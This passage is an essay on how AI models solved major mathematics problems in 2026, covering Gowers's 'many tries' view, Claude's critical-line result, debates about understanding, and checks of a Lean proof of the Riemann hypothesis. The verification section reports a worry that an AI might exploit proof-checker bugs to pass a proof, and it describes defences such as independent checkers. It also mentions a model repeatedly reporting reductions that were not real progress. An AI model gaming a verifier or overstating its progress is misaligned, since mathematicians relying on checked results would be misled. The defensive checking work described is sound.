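The number of solved problems also doesn't show how the model solved them. Some mathematicians accept all of these results but doubt that the models work the way a good mathematician does. They suspect that a model has learned almost every standard technique and tries them very fast until it eventually finds one that works.

The most careful version of this view comes from Gowers's blog post of 12 August 2026 on large language models (LLMs), *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* Gowers had already raised his opinion of such systems in May. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), he described the model producing a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical help from him. The August post calls OpenAI's ten results "extraordinarily impressive" but asks why there had not been many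 more. Models work much faster than people, so if they were also better at every part of mathematics, there should have been a flood of results by then.

### Examples, counterexamples and theorems

Gowers noticed that for almost all of the most famous problems solved by early August, the model had shown that some object exists. Examples include the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture, non-sofic groups and the Ramsey question about colouring lines. Models had also proved general statements, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, but he thought the strongest of these were mostly below the level of the strongest counterexamples.

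Gowers thinks that saying models are good at finding counterexamples explains little, because it is hard to say what a counterexample is. The obvious definition, an object that refutes a statement beginning "every", is too broad. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, which means that there is some number N beyond which the claim always holds. That N is formally a counterexample to the statement "for every N, some odd number beyond N is not a sum of three primes", but nobody would describe the theorem that way.

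Gowers compares it with a result Efim Gluskin proved in 1981 about normed spaces, which are ways of measuring length in n dimensions. Each space is determined by its unit ball, the set of points at distance at most 1 from the centre. In the plane, the unit ball can be a disc, an ellipse, a square or any other convex shape symmetric about its centre. Two such shapes can be compared by stretching, shearing or rotating the first so that it fits inside the second as snugly as possible, and then finding the factor by which it must grow to cover the second. The factor is 1 for a disc and an ellipse, because stretching turns one into the other, and √2 for a disc and a square.

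A theorem of Fritz John puts every shape within a factor √n of a ball, so any two shapes are within √n × √n = n of each other. It wasn't obvious whether any pair comes close to this limit. Even the cube and the octahedron, or their relatives in higher dimensions, differ only by a factor of around √n. Gluskin showed that much worse pairs exist, and he found them by choosing shapes at random. With d(X, Y) for the factor between X and Y, the two results are:

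- Vinogradov: there is an N such that for every odd n ≥ N there are primes p, q and r with p + q + r = n.
- Gluskin: there is a c > 0 such that for every n there are n-dimensional shapes X and Y with d(X, Y) ≥ cn.

Vinogradov's and Gluskin's results both have the form "there is, for every, there are", yet mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second an example. The whole difficulty in Vinogradov's result is making the primes add up to the given n. In Gluskin's, it is easy to find shapes of dimension n, and the challenge is to get them far apart. The distinction therefore depends on which condition is hard to meet, which the logical form does not show.

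Proving general statements also involves searching for objects. To show that no continuous deformation turns the surface of a doughnut into a sphere, mathematicians look for a property that deformations preserve and that only one of the two surfaces has. Whether a result is called a "counterexample" also depends partly on what people believed beforehand. Few experts were confident that all groups are sofic, so Gowers prefers to call OpenAI's group the first example of a non-sofic one. He had once tried to prove what turned out to be the right answer to the Ramsey question, so he saw that result as an example too.

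### Wide knowledge and speed

Since existence statements appear throughout mathematics, Gowers looked elsewhere for the models' strength. It seemed certain to him that models know a great deal of mathematics, so they will probably find a solution that uses a fairly standard argument, and that they are fast enough to fail many times. He therefore expected them to do best where the right method is to try many ideas, not necessarily novel ones, "until at some point you get lucky". He expected people to keep an advantage, for the moment, on problems that call for a surprising or conceptual argument, which a mathematician reaches by studying one problem more deeply.

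His evidence was that experts were often amazed by the solutions at first, but decided on closer inspection that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. François Charton, an AI engineer at AxiomMath, credits language models in Physics World with the related strength of finding similar problems and proofs in past literature.

This account still has to explain why so many of the successes were examples. Gowers lists eight ways of looking for one and guesses which of them suit a model:

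| Method | What the searcher does | Gowers's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Tests standard examples one after another | Suits models |
| Standard constructions | Combines basic examples, for instance by taking products or limits | No verdict |
| Metavariables | Leaves the object unspecified, starts proving that it works, and notes what the proof requires of it | Needs judgement |
| Proving the opposite | Tries to show that no such object exists, and learns from where the proof breaks down | Needs judgement |
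| Successive approximation | Makes a plausible guess, works out what is wrong with it and corrects it | Needs judgement |
| "Just do it" | Builds the object in stages, meeting one more requirement at each | Suits models |
| Random choice | Shows that an object picked at random probably works | Suits models, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
| Generic choice | Shows that the objects that fail are negligibly few | Suits models |

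Gowers uses "judgement" to mean what he calls a "nose", the ability to sense whether an approach is getting anywhere. If a proof takes twelve steps and each step offers ten choices, there are 10¹² possible paths. A mathematician who can reliably discard eight of the ten choices at each step has only 2¹² = 4,096 paths left. A fast machine can do without this skill in a short search, but speed can't make up for it in a long search with many branches.

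When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, the model often suggested approaches that looked much less promising after careful thought. It also repeatedly reported that it had reduced the problem to a narrower one, but these reductions eventually stopped seeming like progress. Gowers gives two reasons why this might not improve by itself. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so training on them gives a model few examples of abandoning a bad direction. And a system that can search widely has less need to learn to rule out unpromising approaches.

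He held these views tentatively. He said models might develop a nose through training within a year or two, and he thought they would probably learn whatever they still lacked. He admitted he hoped people would keep contributing for a while.

### Others who take this view

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author, sorts that summer's AI successes into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. The others apply known techniques that experts on the problem did not know or did not think to use. None required an extensive new theory, and the essay describes current models as strong at searching and recombining but weak at building such theories. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview with the Toronto mathematician, similarly describes models that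 calculate, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but struggle with intuition and with building theories.

The essay's main example is the unit distance problem. According to the essay, an algebraic number theorist who had deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but nobody with that expertise had a reason to look. Most people who worked on the problem believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. A reader's comment on Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* also suggests that people may have missed the counterexample because they thought the conjecture was true.

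This suggests a simpler explanation of the counterexample pattern, unrelated to how models search. When people spend decades trying to prove a false conjecture, they can miss an easy refutation, and the first capable newcomer without their prejudice will find it. This explanation fits the unit distance problem well, but not the Ramsey question, where Gowers, for one, had been looking in the right direction, or non-sofic groups, for which researchers had already published several proposed constructions.

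The Jacobian counterexample is harder to explain by the "many tries" view than it first appears. Although the problem seems ideal for brute force, the number of possible maps is enormous, and according to benn, in *Brute intelligence*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao said that raw search could not have found this one. The Schneier essay therefore supposes that the model combined extensive search with some kind of learned intuition. If so, the model already had something like an instinct for promising approaches, at least with polynomials.

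### Claude and the critical line

Two days before Gowers's post, Anthropic published a result that tests the view better than any of his examples, because the company also released records of the work. The result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals 0. All but some well-understood zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these all lie on the critical line, where the real part is exactly 1/2.

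Mathematicians have measured progress toward proving the Riemann hypothesis by the proportion of the zeta function's zeros they can show are on the critical line. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that the proportion is positive. Norman Levinson reached a third in 1974 and Brian Conrey two fifths in 1989, and by 2020 the record was 5/12, or about 41.6%. Claude raised it to 67.2%.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that nobody had asked for this result. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each received a separate task. Two developed the key mathematical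 ideas, with ideas contributed by 13 others. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and the two sessions produced 31 million tokens. Anthropic describes Sumner's part as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going", and adds that a prompt with similar encouragement had helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

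The central argument is short. A zero off the critical line always has a mirror image at the same height on the other side of the line. Take a stretch of heights containing N zeros, and suppose for simplicity that none is repeated. If a of them lie on the line and the others form p mirror pairs, then

N = a + 2p

From these zeros one can build a square table of numbers, a matrix, using a formula of André Weil. The same formula lets one calculate the matrix, up to a negligible error, from the prime numbers, without knowing where the zeros are. A matrix of this kind has a certain number of positive eigenvalues, which can be pictured as independent directions in which it is positive. Each zero on the line supplies at most one such direction, and so does each mirror pair, although a pair contains two zeros. If there are m positive directions, then

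a + p ≥ m

Doubling this and subtracting the first equation gives

a ≥ 2m − N

The calculation with primes shows that m is at least about three quarters of N, so at least half of the zeros are on the line. For example, if there are 100 zeros and 75 positive directions, at least 50 of the zeros must be on the line. A later run replaced the step that gives three quarters with a sharper inequality, which raised the proven share of zeros on the line from half to two thirds. A better choice of one function in the construction raised it to 67.2%.

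Most of the ingredients were old. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery used the same calculation with primes to study the zeros. He assumed the Riemann hypothesis and deduced that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated (Goldston and Suriajaya, 2025, *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line*). *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), the paper on the new result, describes the work that followed. Farzad Aryan, followed by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that the calculation holds wherever the zeros are. Enrico Bombieri had already observed in 2000 that the negative directions of such a matrix count the mirror pairs. The remaining obstacle was that Montgomery's deduction needed every term in a sum over the zeros to be positive, which can fail for zeros off the line. Goldston and Suriajaya identified this obstacle and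 asked what would follow if somebody could remove it. Claude removed it by counting positive directions, which works even if some terms are not positive.

The Oxford number theorist James Maynard thought this mattered. He told Scientific American for *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to supply one. He saw no way to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved only in November. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not have settled the hypothesis, since a vanishingly small share could still lie elsewhere. Andrew Sutherland took the result as evidence that AI can do interesting research beyond solving the specific problems people give it.

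The result partly fits Gowers's description, since there were hundreds of failures, half of the subagents produced nothing, and the tools came from the literature. The decisive step fits less well. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), an annotated log of the subagent that found this step, records that the copy of Claude in charge had told the subagent to count negative directions, hoping to limit the number of zeros off the line. The subagent concluded that this could not work because the count was zero in every range it could compute. About an hour and a half later, it wrote down the opposite idea, counting the positive directions. None of the files it had read contained that argument. Working out why an approach fails and then reversing it looks much more like the methods in Gowers's table that need judgement than like trying standard tricks one after another.

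However, the log leaves out the model's private reasoning, and the subagent logged almost nothing for about 37 minutes before the new argument appeared. Readers therefore can't tell whether it saw the reversal quickly or first worked through many other ideas. Claude itself wrote the explanatory notes afterwards. The log also shows that Sumner did slightly more than encourage the model. He asked for more ideas and directions, and the next morning typed "Push it to ⅔". Two thirds was Montgomery's figure, so the second run had a sensible target, but not a method for reaching it.

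The system initially treated its result as suspect. The subagent listed "Too strong to be new" as its main concern, and the copy in charge judged the claim probably wrong and assigned three other copies to look for the error. A human expert would have been suspicious too, since progress from Selberg's result to 41.6% had taken 80 years.

### Replies to the view

Much human mathematics also consists of recombining known ideas. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 for what Quanta Magazine (2026) describes as a career built on borrowing techniques from one area of mathematics and using them in another. He expects models to overtake people very soon, and predicts in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI will become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". It is odd to fault a machine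 for recombining known ideas when a person can win a Fields Medal for it. The Schneier essay largely supports this view, and counts choosing the right direction and recognising an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. The argument is weaker against Gowers, who claims only that people still have an edge on problems that require deep search and good judgement.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for Gowers's evidence. Almost any proof looks easier once someone has found it, so when an expert says that a small hint would have been enough, finding the hint may have been most of the difficulty. "Use class field towers" is four words long, but in nearly eighty years nobody had thought of using them to disprove the unit distance conjecture. A critic in 1981 could likewise have said that Gluskin's proof merely applied a known technique, because mathematicians had been proving that objects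 exist by choosing them at random since the 1940s. Random choice is on Gowers's own list of methods that suit a machine, yet he calls Gluskin's idea beautiful and highly influential.

Judgements that people made before a solution appeared are more reliable, because hindsight can't have influenced them. On the critical line, specialists had described the obstacle in print but had not removed it, which is good evidence that removing it was hard. Some earlier judgements support Gowers instead. According to Quanta Magazine, when Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in 2023, he wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős had not known could solve many of the obscure ones. This suggests that many of the Erdős problems solved since then needed only known methods.

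Later results have weakened the counterexample pattern. It held in September, when OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof again produced an example. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that the flow involves forcing, an outside push on the fluid. But most of the October results are general proofs, and the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about every zero. The October release also included the flood of results that Gowers had found missing. In a 2026 Nature feature, Litt had been similarly puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning were not already making big discoveries.

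These later proofs weaken the pattern more than they weaken Gowers's explanation, because he never claimed that models could prove only existence statements. A fast model with wide knowledge could prove hundreds of general theorems if standard techniques were enough to prove them. Many open problems may have needed only someone who knew the right two fields and had a few hours to spare.

### How to tell many tries from a new idea

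Gowers said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would change his mind. That problem generalises the question of how many of the 81 cards in the game Set one can lay out without including a valid set of three (the answer is 20). A version of the game with n features instead of four has 3ⁿ cards, and earlier upper bounds on how many one could lay out were only slightly smaller than that. The 2016 proof lowered the bound to about 2.756ⁿ by a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians rushed to find further uses for it.

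His test depends on surprise, which varies from one expert to another, and a surprising idea may still come from an obscure paper in the training data. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that if a model ever produces such a proof, people will argue about whether the idea came from the training data.

A stronger test would check both whether the decisive step in a proof has a precedent in earlier work and how many failed attempts the model made before finding it. A step with no precedent, found after few failed attempts, would be strong evidence against the "many tries" view. If the step were standard and came after thousands of failed attempts, the view would be right about that proof. Both facts are needed because a long blind search sometimes finds something new, and a quick success may reproduce something from the model's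 training data.

There is good evidence that the critical-line result had no precedent. Claude's subagents checked 54 papers without finding it, and the specialists who had come closest had left the question open. At least 650 ideas and 30 subagents led nowhere, but most of these dead ends came from other approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. On this evidence, the model did make many attempts, and one of them contained a new idea.

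The October results are harder to judge. A single agent working for about three hours cannot have explored as much as 60 subagents did in a day and a half, which is some evidence against brute force. But a model can consider and reject many approaches within one attempt, and outsiders have seen very little of the reasoning behind these results.

Gowers also suggests two experiments. One would give carefully designed problems to weaker models whose training had limited their exposure to the mathematical literature, and look for what the solved problems have in common. The other would reduce a model's reward during training if it explored too many dead ends or took the answer from the literature. If this model then solved problems that faster models with more knowledge of the literature could not, that would be evidence that those models had failed for lack of judgement.

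## The view that proving theorems is not the measure of a mathematician

Other mathematicians would keep their opinion even if all of those experiments favoured the machines. They accept that AI can prove hard theorems, perhaps with ideas of its own, but deny that this is what makes somebody a good mathematician. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The aim of mathematics is understanding.
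2. While only people could prove hard theorems, a new theorem was a good sign that somebody had understood something new.
3. A machine can now supply the theorem without the understanding.
4. So a count of theorems no longer measures what mathematicians do.

### Understanding as the aim

The geometer William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, gave the best-known defence of this aim in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He rejected the picture of mathematicians as people who start from axioms and try to prove or disprove given statements, partly because it doesn't explain where the statements come from. He thought the objections to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem came from a desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about it. He compared this to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes, only to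 find they have no use for the list.

Thurston's early career had taught him the same lesson. He proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Thurston thought many approachable questions remained. He believed people left because his papers were too hard for newcomers to read and because little credit seemed to be left for anyone else. He had assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves. Mathematicians now fear that AI will drive people out of many fields at once.

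In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that answers are of little use without understanding, because people who lack it usually ask the wrong question. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Cohn writes that even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it.

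Not everyone shares this aim. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics, using as an example one of Thurston's theorems, whose proof he never fully published. They complained in their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published proofs. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, warn against treating this much-quoted essay as the voice of the profession, since equally distinguished mathematicians describe their work very differently.

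Gowers (2026) disagrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. He describes a spectrum from people who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, to people who want to understand and value problems as a means. He counts himself among the problem-solvers and doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. For them, a machine that solves the problems has done what they were trying to do.

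### What a definition contributes

David Bessis left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes an unwritten code under which mathematicians get no credit for definitions, lose credit for explaining things, and get the best jobs for proving the hardest theorems. He thinks the code served mathematics well for a long time because deep theorems are so hard for humans that they could prove them only by forming new concepts, so whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly invented some. Bessis also quotes Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions, as saying that nobody finds the right ones by pure thought, without a problem that requires them.

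Bessis's main example is a theorem of his own, which grew out of the study of braids. Three strings can run from the corners of a triangular plate down to the corners of a second plate. If the lower plate is rotated by a third of a turn, each string ends below the next corner and the strings form a braid. Three such turns make a full twist. If the strings hang in a row instead, half a turn swaps the outer two, and two half turns make a full twist. Mathematicians call a braid periodic if repeating it enough times gives some number of full twists.

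A Garside structure is a way of calculating with braids. It singles out one special braid and breaks every braid into standard pieces. It also makes it easy to find the braids that commute with the special one, meaning that performing the two in either order gives the same result. Braids on three strings have two natural Garside structures, one built around the half turn and the other around the third of a turn. Specialists wondered why there were two, and some hoped that any periodic braid could serve as the special one. In *Garside categories, periodic loops and cyclic sets*, Bessis answers the general version of this question with "Almost!" He had no counterexample, but believed the question was posed in the wrong language.

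A circle shows how a change of language can help. Journeys around it that start and end at one marked point each make a whole number of turns, so no journey repeated three times adds up to exactly one turn. Suppose instead that three equally spaced points A, B and C are marked, and journeys can run between any of them. The journeys from A to B, B to C and C to A are each a third of a turn, and together they make one turn. Journeys from A back to A are the same as before, so the change adds thirds of a turn without losing anything. The journeys with one marked point form a group, in which any journey can follow any other, while those with three form a groupoid, in which a journey can follow another only if it starts where the other ended.

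Bessis did something similar with Garside structures. His Definition 9.3 adds starting points until the system has enough symmetry. By his Theorem 0.5, every periodic element then essentially becomes the special element of some enlarged system. Once the definitions were in place, Bessis writes, the proof took only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem ought to exist and finding a language in which it was easy to state. He later used Definition 9.3 to settle a classical conjecture about spaces built from reflections, which made his reputation. A count of his theorems would include that result but leave out the definition, which he considers the better work.

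The example also suggests that a model with wide knowledge could supply some concepts as valuable as Definition 9.3 by matching distant literatures. Daan Krammer, and independently François Digne and Jean Michel, had already moved from groups to groupoids. While working out his definition, Bessis discovered that it was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have noticed the resemblance before he did. He expects mathematics to contain a huge number of unnoticed connections like this, and models to be very good at finding them.

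### Theorems that arrive without an explanation

In April, Bessis imagined an AI company spending a few billion dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line proof in Lean, though he did not expect exactly that to happen. November's proof was more than eight times that length.

The style of machine-written proofs can be a difficulty, as well as their length. Bessis quotes Daniel Litt, who compared human and machine solutions to the first set of First Proof problems. Litt found that the human authors made their main ideas and obstacles clear, and often invented objects and terms to describe what they were doing, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Cohn calls such writing "math slop". He writes that it may be correct and contain important new ideas, but that checking it can be miserable work that earns little credit.

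A dispute earlier in 2026 shows why this matters even when software has checked the proof. Maryna Viazovska had won a Fields Medal for finding the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions and, with others, in 24. The Mathlib community had spent years writing these proofs in Lean when the company Math Inc used AI to produce a complete version of about 200,000 lines. According to Bessis, it offered no definitions that others could easily build on. To make it useful, somebody would have to rewrite the one-off formal proof in general terms so that it fits the rest of the library, which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls canonization. This often changes the definitions and sometimes the theorem. But Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first, which left little reward for whoever did the rest. The volunteers were angry for much the same reason that Thurston's colleagues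 had left the field of foliations.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, Viazovska and Scholze, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields. But they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies racing to solve them as a benchmark could destroy sources of new ideas. They also worried about students, who learn to do research by working on such problems. More than 7,200 people signed within five days.

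The medallists' complaint depends on what open problems are for. Cohn says that people often publish lists of them as an invitation to others, not as a request for answers. He had tried for years to solve the sphere-packing problem, but he was glad when Viazovska succeeded because her solution gave him new lines of work. Tao, quoted by Willison, warns that companies are using up the supply of good problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He adds that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if a mere rumour can trigger a huge AI effort to pursue them.

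### The race to simplify a proof

The best evidence on whether people can learn from these proofs comes from one of OpenAI's October papers, which proves that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Such a zero would be a real number very close to 1 at which an L-function equals 0. Number theorists use L-functions, which are relatives of the Riemann zeta function, to study how the primes interact with other numbers. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had tried for decades to prove that there are no such zeros, told Quanta Magazine for *Transformation* that seeing the proof was "quite emotional".

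Simpler proofs began to appear within weeks. Ben Green of Oxford found one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra. Tao called it particularly elegant, and Green claimed no human originality for it. Three other people used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to refine Green's version, and one of them, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, cut it to three pages. Barreto says he was looking for more elementary tools and the shorter length was a by-product. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another simplified version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main idea, tries to fill in the details, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

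This episode supports Thurston's account of what mathematicians want. A stronger theorem in the same release already implied that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, so nobody needed another proof to be sure of it, but several people immediately began looking for a better one. The episode also weakens the third premise. The proof arrived without much understanding but led to some within a month, and AI did much of the explaining. However, this was a famous problem, and many specialists were waiting for a solution. The release contained hundreds of other results, and most are unlikely to prompt a similar search for better proofs.

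### Questions and concepts made by machines

Mathematicians were working on computer-generated questions long before language models existed. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures about networks, including one that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links among them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. In 2021 a neural network learned to predict one number that describes a knot from various geometric measurements of it. An analysis of the network showed which measurements mattered most for the prediction. The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, and proved a theorem about it.

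Other people have already used methods from the AI proofs of 2026, for example in the work that followed the unit distance result. There is much less evidence that AI has contributed new concepts. Xie's survey found no new foundational theory, and the strange new code in the Unique Games paper could be useful elsewhere or could work only once.

One likely reason is that nobody can automatically check whether a concept is useful. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, observes that the tasks AI tools do well all have an explicit local goal, so the tools can test candidates and reject those that fail. Lean can check whether a definition makes sense, but not whether anybody will want to use it in ten years. Training that rewards correct proofs therefore encourages good definitions only when they help with the proof at hand.

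Even some who hold this view expect AI to match or surpass human mathematicians. Bessis expects artificial systems eventually to surpass people at all aspects of mathematical creativity, though not as a simple continuation of current trends. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, stresses that mathematicians also find definitions and build theories, but expects AI to be as creative as the best of them "pretty soon". According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Tsimerman told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI would be proposing conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years.

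### Replies to the view

Juhász opposes proposals to keep AI away from certain problems. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that mathematics should add to public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He imagines cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure found by AI because they value the slow process of research. He argues that if the solutions to mathematical problems are worth having, the public should get them as soon as possible, and if they are not, mathematicians must explain why anyone should pay for the work.

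This is a strong case against banning AI, but it leaves out a third possibility, that a problem can be worth working on even if its answer is worth little. An exercise, for example, is useful to a student even though the teacher already knows the solution. Thurston made a similar point in a 2010 answer on the website MathOverflow, which Susam reposted as *Thurston's Paean*. He wrote that Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture matter mainly because the attempts to prove them increased people's understanding. The cancer comparison fits applied mathematics better, because an engineer may need the answer itself.

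Juhász also replies that most solved problems lead to new mathematics. The simplified Landau–Siegel proofs and the work that followed the unit distance result support him. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that a formally checked machine proof gives mathematicians one more tool, since they already rely routinely on theorems they have never fully digested. The medallists could answer that somebody understands the proofs of most of those theorems and can help adapt them when needed, whereas a proof that nobody has digested can be used only in its original form.

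Juhász suspects that mathematicians changed their standard once machines met it. He writes that for generations most of them prized solutions to old problems, and that they began calling problems mere proxies for theory only once AI produced such solutions. Bessis admits that this looks like a convenient excuse. But the idea is older, since Thurston published it in 1994 and Bessis quoted him in a book written about five years before his own 2026 essay. Mathematicians nevertheless seldom applied it to one another before 2026. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding. In the second response, he points out that universities have long counted papers and rewarded output, and he finds it odd to blame machines for producing it efficiently.

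### Evidence that would count against it

Whether anything could refute the view depends on whose understanding counts. Thurston stressed that mathematicians find ways for people to understand mathematics. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, would make human understanding part of the definition of a mathematician. If the product of mathematics is by definition better human understanding, people will always be needed to receive it, whatever machines achieve. That may be a good reason to keep paying mathematicians, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could do the same intellectual work.

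The claim that models prove theorems without forming useful concepts is easier to test. It would be weakened if mathematicians outside the AI companies used a definition that a model had introduced in their own papers and taught it to students because it made the subject clearer. It would also be weakened if a model, by itself, chose a series of conjectures that specialists found worth years of effort. Researchers could also give specialists questions written by models and by colleagues, without saying who wrote which, and check a few years later which had led to more new work.

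Any such test takes time. Bessis never submitted the paper containing Definition 9.3 to a journal, but others later adopted its language and filled in much of the missing groundwork in a 700-page book.

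## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis: who supplied the ideas

All three views depend partly on whether the decisive ideas in these proofs came from machines or from the people working with them. The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, which the number theorist Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this is the sum

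ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

When s is 2, for example, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains Euler's discovery that multiplying together the factors 1/(1 − p^(−s)), one for each prime p, gives the same total. The totals match because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Multiplying the factors for 2 and 3, for instance, produces the terms for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and every other number built from 2s and 3s, once each. The zeta function therefore carries information about the primes.

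Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers a + bi. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros), and at infinitely many other points, including one near 1/2 + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other points lie on the critical line, where a is exactly 1/2.

The positions of the zeros limit how irregularly the primes can be distributed. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the standard estimate is too high by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. A zero with a real part larger than 1/2 would eventually cause much larger errors.

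On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean proof about 17 million lines long, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The code also proves the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

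### Why mathematicians accept the proof

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. They had checked four things, first that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. In words, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean still has to give it some value. The definition comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory have vetted it, which rules out the possibility that the proof is of an easier theorem mislabeled as the Riemann hypothesis.

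The statements about Dirichlet L-functions had not received the same scrutiny, because they came with Alpöge's release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Some of these functions have zeros with real part 0, so the general statement is true only because it is restricted to zeros with real part strictly greater than 0.

Another result makes a mistake in the main definition even less likely. Maier reports that the proof, combined with older Lean code, yields Robin's inequality. Under this inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is about 0.577. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, but its statement doesn't involve the zeta function.

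The second check was that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process every file without finding an error or a missing piece. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled. The 8,322 files from Mathlib, the library on which the proof depends, were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered them. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

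Code can compile without proving what its title suggests, so for the third check, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Sutherland also had Lean list every axiom behind the five main theorems, and only Lean's three standard axioms appeared. Any unproved assumption that Alpöge or Claude had added as an axiom would have been on that list.

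The last check was on the proof itself, and it had to allow for bugs in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked. Still, he spent part of his leave that summer working on con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

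The checkers worked from a plain export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not run. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in a little over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Nanoda, which other people had written independently in another programming language, took 28 minutes on 80 threads. Some runs failed to finish, but none of these had found a wrong step. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, and another checker, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five modules until Sutherland raised it.

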